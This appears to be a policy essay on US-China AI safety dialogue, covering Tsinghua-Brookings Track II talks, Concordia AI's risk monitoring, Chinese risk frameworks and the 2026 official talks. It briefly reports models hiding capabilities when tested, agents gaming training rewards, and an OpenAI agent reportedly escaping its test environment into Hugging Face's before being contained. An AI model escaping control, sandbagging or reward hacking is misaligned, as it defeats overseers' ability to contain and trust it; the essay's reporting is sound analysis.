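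The contributors asked for loss-of-control evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do. A companion report gives ten principles for AI agents. For example, an agent should have only the permissions it needs, and people should be able to interrupt it.

The contributors also acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This weakens the simplest form of the second view because, if the contributors are right, some developers already know what they should be doing and another forum won't help much.

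The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as a contributor. Zhang had earlier worked as a senior adviser. Bengio presented the findings of the report's interim edition to a Chinese audience at a Concordia AI forum in July 2024. Tse co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Oxford and other Western institutions. It discusses the difficulty of applying ordinary risk management (identifying, analyzing and reducing risks) to frontier AI.

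### Have Chinese developers changed what they do?

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own large models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework written with Concordia AI. The framework covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. For each danger, it sets a warning line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, beyond which the model should not be developed or deployed further.

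Concordia AI said the framework resembled those of developers elsewhere, and the Hong Kong forum is one plausible way those developers' ideas reached the Shanghai laboratory. Zhou Bowen shared a panel there with Anthropic's Sellitto, and by July 2024 Zhou was running the laboratory. But Anthropic's policy was already public, so the laboratory's staff could have read it without meeting anyone. It is unclear whether the framework has ever led the laboratory to delay or withhold a model.

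The evidence on commercial developers is more mixed. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, has outside reviewers grade the leading companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Zhipu, listed as Z.ai, had shared more than before about how it assesses risks. Elon Musk's xAI had too, so this may have been an industry trend. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with xAI and the French company Mistral.

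Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the institute's survey, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers rely largely on public information, so a company can get a bad grade for secrecy as well as for bad practice. An Alibaba employee contributed to the Singapore Consensus that same month, but one employee's participation evidently doesn't commit a company to openness.

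Concordia AI also tests models. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, gave each model a "Risk Index" in four areas and tracked the highest index any model had reached in each. Over the previous year, that record rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Because the record reflects only the worst model, one careless release can raise it even if most developers are improving. The indices of the GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout. Those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell.

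The 2026 results were worse. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. By then the platform covered more than 80 models from 16 companies and had added harmful manipulation as a fifth risk.

All of this evidence is about models, and we can infer very little from it about Concordia AI's influence. The DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen scores fell before Concordia AI published its first report, so that report can't have caused the fall. Private advice might have helped, but so might Chinese regulation or demand from foreign customers. The 2026 rise seems to count against the second view, since it came after more than two years of forums, but nobody knows how high the indices would have been without the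 forums.

A better test is which companies changed. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming their training rewards, and Moonshot's limits on the hacking ability of its Kimi model. Zhipu and ByteDance fit the second view well, because Zhipu's chief scientist signed the Venice statement and a ByteDance employee contributed to the Singapore Consensus. But DeepSeek and Moonshot also acted, and neither had anyone on the Consensus list.

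Concordia AI reported Moonshot's change in October, three months after the Singapore Consensus listed cyber misuse among its research priorities. Moonshot may have drawn on the Consensus, or its engineers may have independently had the same fairly obvious concern.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes two attendees' differing impressions of Chinese safety work. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that regulators cared mainly about controlling information. Several people told him that US chip restrictions leave the labs with less computing power for safety tests, an argument that also serves companies that want more chips. Paul Triolo saw a maturing network of evaluators, including I-AIIG and the Shanghai laboratory. They may both be right, since evaluators can become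 more skilled without changing how the companies they want to test behave.

If Graylin is right about the labs, foreign safety practices will reach them mostly through Chinese rules and standards, which Concordia AI and the Tsinghua professors are better placed to influence than they are to persuade a start-up. His picture of the regulators may already be out of date, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology, and that the standards committee TC260 had updated its AI safety framework. The evaluators still lack power over companies, though. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand access to another developer's model before release, or that a bad test result would automatically affect whether regulators approve it.

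## Contact with UK and US safety bodies, and the case for limits

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for their governments, so they are obvious partners for China's evaluators. Singer and colleagues report that the British institute had approached Chinese organizations by June 2025, but they don't name the organizations or report the outcome.

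People from both sides have attended the same events. British and American delegates came to CnAISDA's closed session in July 2026, though it is unclear whether any of them worked for the two institutes. Shared writing projects have involved somewhat closer contact. The British institute and its parent department published the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Zhang Ya-Qin and Kwan Yee Ng worked on. Someone from the institute later contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which Xue and Zhang helped to steer. But people can write such documents together without revealing how a government tests a company's unreleased model.

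Joint testing is much more sensitive. Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to have trouble finding a foreign institute willing to take part, and it is unclear whether CnAISDA has found one since. The nearest precedent they give is Singapore's red-teaming work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. China was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, and it is unclear whether anyone has invited it to join.

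China and Britain have held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The dialogue covered development and governance, but it isn't evidence that the two countries' evaluators work together.

The American institute was in a weaker position to respond. Its founding director resigned shortly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute that June. Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with CnAISDA.

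### Seven years of talks with Brookings

CISS has a much longer relationship with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The two began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams meet in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024).

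The main subject is military AI. By that April, the teams had agreed that weapons using AI should follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of both delegations have written about military AI for a joint publication, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

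Their other main product is a glossary, which Brookings (2024) first published that August and has extended twice. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who takes part, called the result a shared glossary, China Daily reported, though the two teams publish separate definitions for comparison. Dong Ting of CISS told the newspaper that the point was partly to understand "why we define things differently."

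Seven years of meetings produced a glossary, which is useful because two governments that mean different things by "autonomous weapon" could sign the same ban and then disagree about what it forbids.

The American participants are fairly modest about what they can do. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who used to work in government, said that Track II lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Ryan Hass of Brookings added that some rounds had seemed to make no progress.

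### The official talks

The governments themselves have talked much less.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official round on AI, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an official AI dialogue |
| September 20, 2026 | The US proposes an AI safety notification system at trade talks in New York |
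| September 25, 2026 | The White House announces the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recalls that the US sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, so he was close to events but not neutral. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda.

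The second attempt started slowly. After the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Quartz (2026) reported that in July, China was still deciding which ministry officials to send and wanted technical talks rather than political ones. If so, Beijing's stated goals, at least, had changed since Geneva.

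The September announcement had little substance. The two governments promised another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The leaders' summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Bessent said on November 10 that the two governments would use the Shenzhen dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the line is working yet, or whether the American testing institute will take part in the exchange.

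The best hint that Tsinghua helped bring any of this about comes from Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher. He said in September that Track II talks had already discussed a notification mechanism like the one Washington was proposing, according to 凤凰网's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. This is only a hint, because crisis hotlines date from the Cold War and American officials could have thought of one for AI without the Track II talks.

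The nuclear statement raises the same problem. The Brookings and CISS teams agreed on human control at least seven months before Biden and Xi did, but AI Safety in China credits the leaders' agreement to the official Geneva round. The order of events doesn't prove China-US Focus's claim that unofficial talks laid "an important foundation" for the official ones, though it may be true. It is also unclear whether any Tsinghua scholar attended the official talks or briefed the Chinese delegation.

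### Lists, bills and visas

American law already limits what the Tsinghua network can do with American partners. Singer and colleagues report that one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organizations to which controlled items can't be exported without a license. They mention no other listed members, but the department can add names at any time.

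Controlled items can include software and technical data. An American researcher can still discuss published work with the academy's staff, but should probably consult a lawyer before bringing along unpublished testing software. Singer and colleagues also point to proposed legislation that would restrict joint AI research with China. Such a law could affect Tsinghua directly, even if the university were never placed on the Entity List.

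Researchers may avoid even legal meetings. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She wants meetings online or in third countries, where scientists need not fear that taking part will make later travel harder.

Each country is suspicious of the other's technology. Xiao notes that the United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. In China, a national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude, and a Chinese company with such a ban is unlikely to welcome American evaluators.

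### The case for pressure

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the strongest argument for keeping cooperation narrow. He accepts that the US and China both have an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind and treats safety talks as a way to get technology.

McGuire, writing before the May 2026 summit, estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States. He said Beijing was trying to close the gap by smuggling chips and by "distillation," or training a model on the outputs of a better one. He therefore thinks any agreement that slowed China's AI development would require Beijing to give up what it most wanted, and that such an agreement would be impossible to verify.

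McGuire also argues that American and Soviet negotiators made no progress on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, which signed their first agreements nine months later. China's leaders have never been through anything similar. He proposes using export controls to create an incentive for limits instead of waiting for an AI disaster to create one. He argues that Washington could extend its lead to 18 or 24 months by closing every loophole, which would give Beijing a reason to accept limits that also applied to the more dangerous American models.

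McGuire criticizes official talks and doesn't discuss the academic ties, but his reasoning extends to them fairly easily. If Chinese diplomats use a safety dialogue to look for technology, Chinese professors who advise the state could do the same at a workshop, where fewer officials are present to notice.

Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, consider unofficial talks a promising way to reduce catastrophic risk, but they identify two dangers. Participants could spread knowledge that helps others build dangerous AI, or accidentally reveal how capable their own country's systems are. This concern gives skeptics a good practical argument. For example, an American engineer who explains why a new safeguard is necessary may also reveal what an unreleased model can do.

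### Xiao's answer, and a middle position

Xiao doesn't name McGuire, but her article works well as a reply. She accepts that the governments distrust each other and will keep competing. She would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, because neither government loses anything by preventing it. Agencies could name emergency contacts first and build a fuller crisis system later. For failures of the AI systems themselves, she proposes a technical group that would meet regularly to compare testing methods and incident reports.

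She also mildly criticizes her own government, writing that Beijing keeps asking for substantive technical talks but hasn't publicly set out an agenda for them.

During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it. This is Xiao's best example of how much international cooperation matters. It shows that Chinese technology can be useful in an American emergency, but anyone can download an open model, so it tells us little about whether Chinese and American institutions would help each other.

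McGuire and Xiao agree more on scope than their titles suggest. McGuire wants talks to cover only safety. In May, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow topics, and Sun has also warned against seeking one grand AI bargain. Drawing on military precedents, Godek and Elmgren similarly find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US-China dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides gain something useful.

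McGuire and Xiao disagree mainly about economic pressure. McGuire would tighten export controls while the talks go on, whereas Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

Singer and colleagues take a middle position that relies less on formal agreements. They suggest that foreigners help create conditions in which China adopts safety measures for its own reasons. Their example is the safety commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, but China's AI Industry Alliance then wrote a domestic version that 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This happened without China having to concede anything to the United States or American officials having to trust a Chinese promise. The drawback is that outsiders have no say in how strictly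 China enforces its version.

### Does Beijing listen to Tsinghua?

The dialogues are worth much more if the Tsinghua participants can influence Chinese policy, and there is some evidence that they can. CnAISDA's launch document of February 2025 called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Two months later, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leaders.

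They also give reasons for doubt. The group holds a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which remains focused on growth. When they wrote, the association hadn't turned its foreign contacts into significant domestic policy, particularly on rigorous testing of frontier models. In early 2025, the AI figure who met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang was Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, then the pride of Chinese AI.

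Xi made safety one of the four parts of his WAIC speech in July 2026, according to Xiao, and the Tsinghua professors have probably helped make such talk respectable. But language is easier to influence than law, so a rule that delayed a Chinese model because it failed a safety test would be far better evidence of their influence.

### Do safety exchanges spread dangerous knowledge?

The risk depends heavily on what people exchange. The Brookings and CISS glossary gives each side's definitions of terms such as "lethality," and it is hard to see how these could help anyone build a weapon. Statements of principle carry just as little risk. A detailed test for biological misuse carries more, because its questions and correct answers could help someone trying to make a pathogen.

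McGuire's own account suggests that the serious leaks happen outside academic workshops. He lists smuggled chips, distillation, rented computing power and American chipmaking technology, and canceling the workshops wouldn't stop any of these.

That isn't conclusive, because the meetings are private and outsiders can't check what people said. The danger would also grow if the exchanges became more technical, as Xiao wants and Bessent has announced. The official exchange of testing methods therefore needs closer supervision than the seven years of glossary work did. Participants could reduce the danger by sharing how they design and score tests but withholding the dangerous questions.

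### Do talks weaken pressure?

In September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced AI chips were not on the agenda in New York, according to 凤凰网. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

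Washington tightened its controls despite talking to China, and Xi still agreed to something. This counts against the fear that dialogue leads to American restraint, and against Xiao's warning about restrictions just before a meeting, although the two leaders might have agreed on more without the restrictions.

The new limits fell well short of McGuire's maximum pressure, since Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, with a license. They also came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid spying allegations involving a Chinese national. Officials may have become tougher more because of the scandal than because of any theory of negotiation. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the curbs could still strain relations.

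The Shenzhen agreement also complicates McGuire's argument that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one," the only military field where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Two and a half years after Geneva, the leaders accepted a principle that covers military decisions much more broadly. But the principle is vague. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time of "major" operations, and keeping a human "involved" could mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when the software recommends it.

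McGuire's main prediction was that Beijing would refuse limits on its ability to catch up, and neither the incident channel nor the Shenzhen principle requires it to accept any. The academic ties have even less bearing on that question, because CISS can't trade away a Chinese model and Brookings can't offer a chip license. Their meetings therefore give neither government much reason to ease the pressure.
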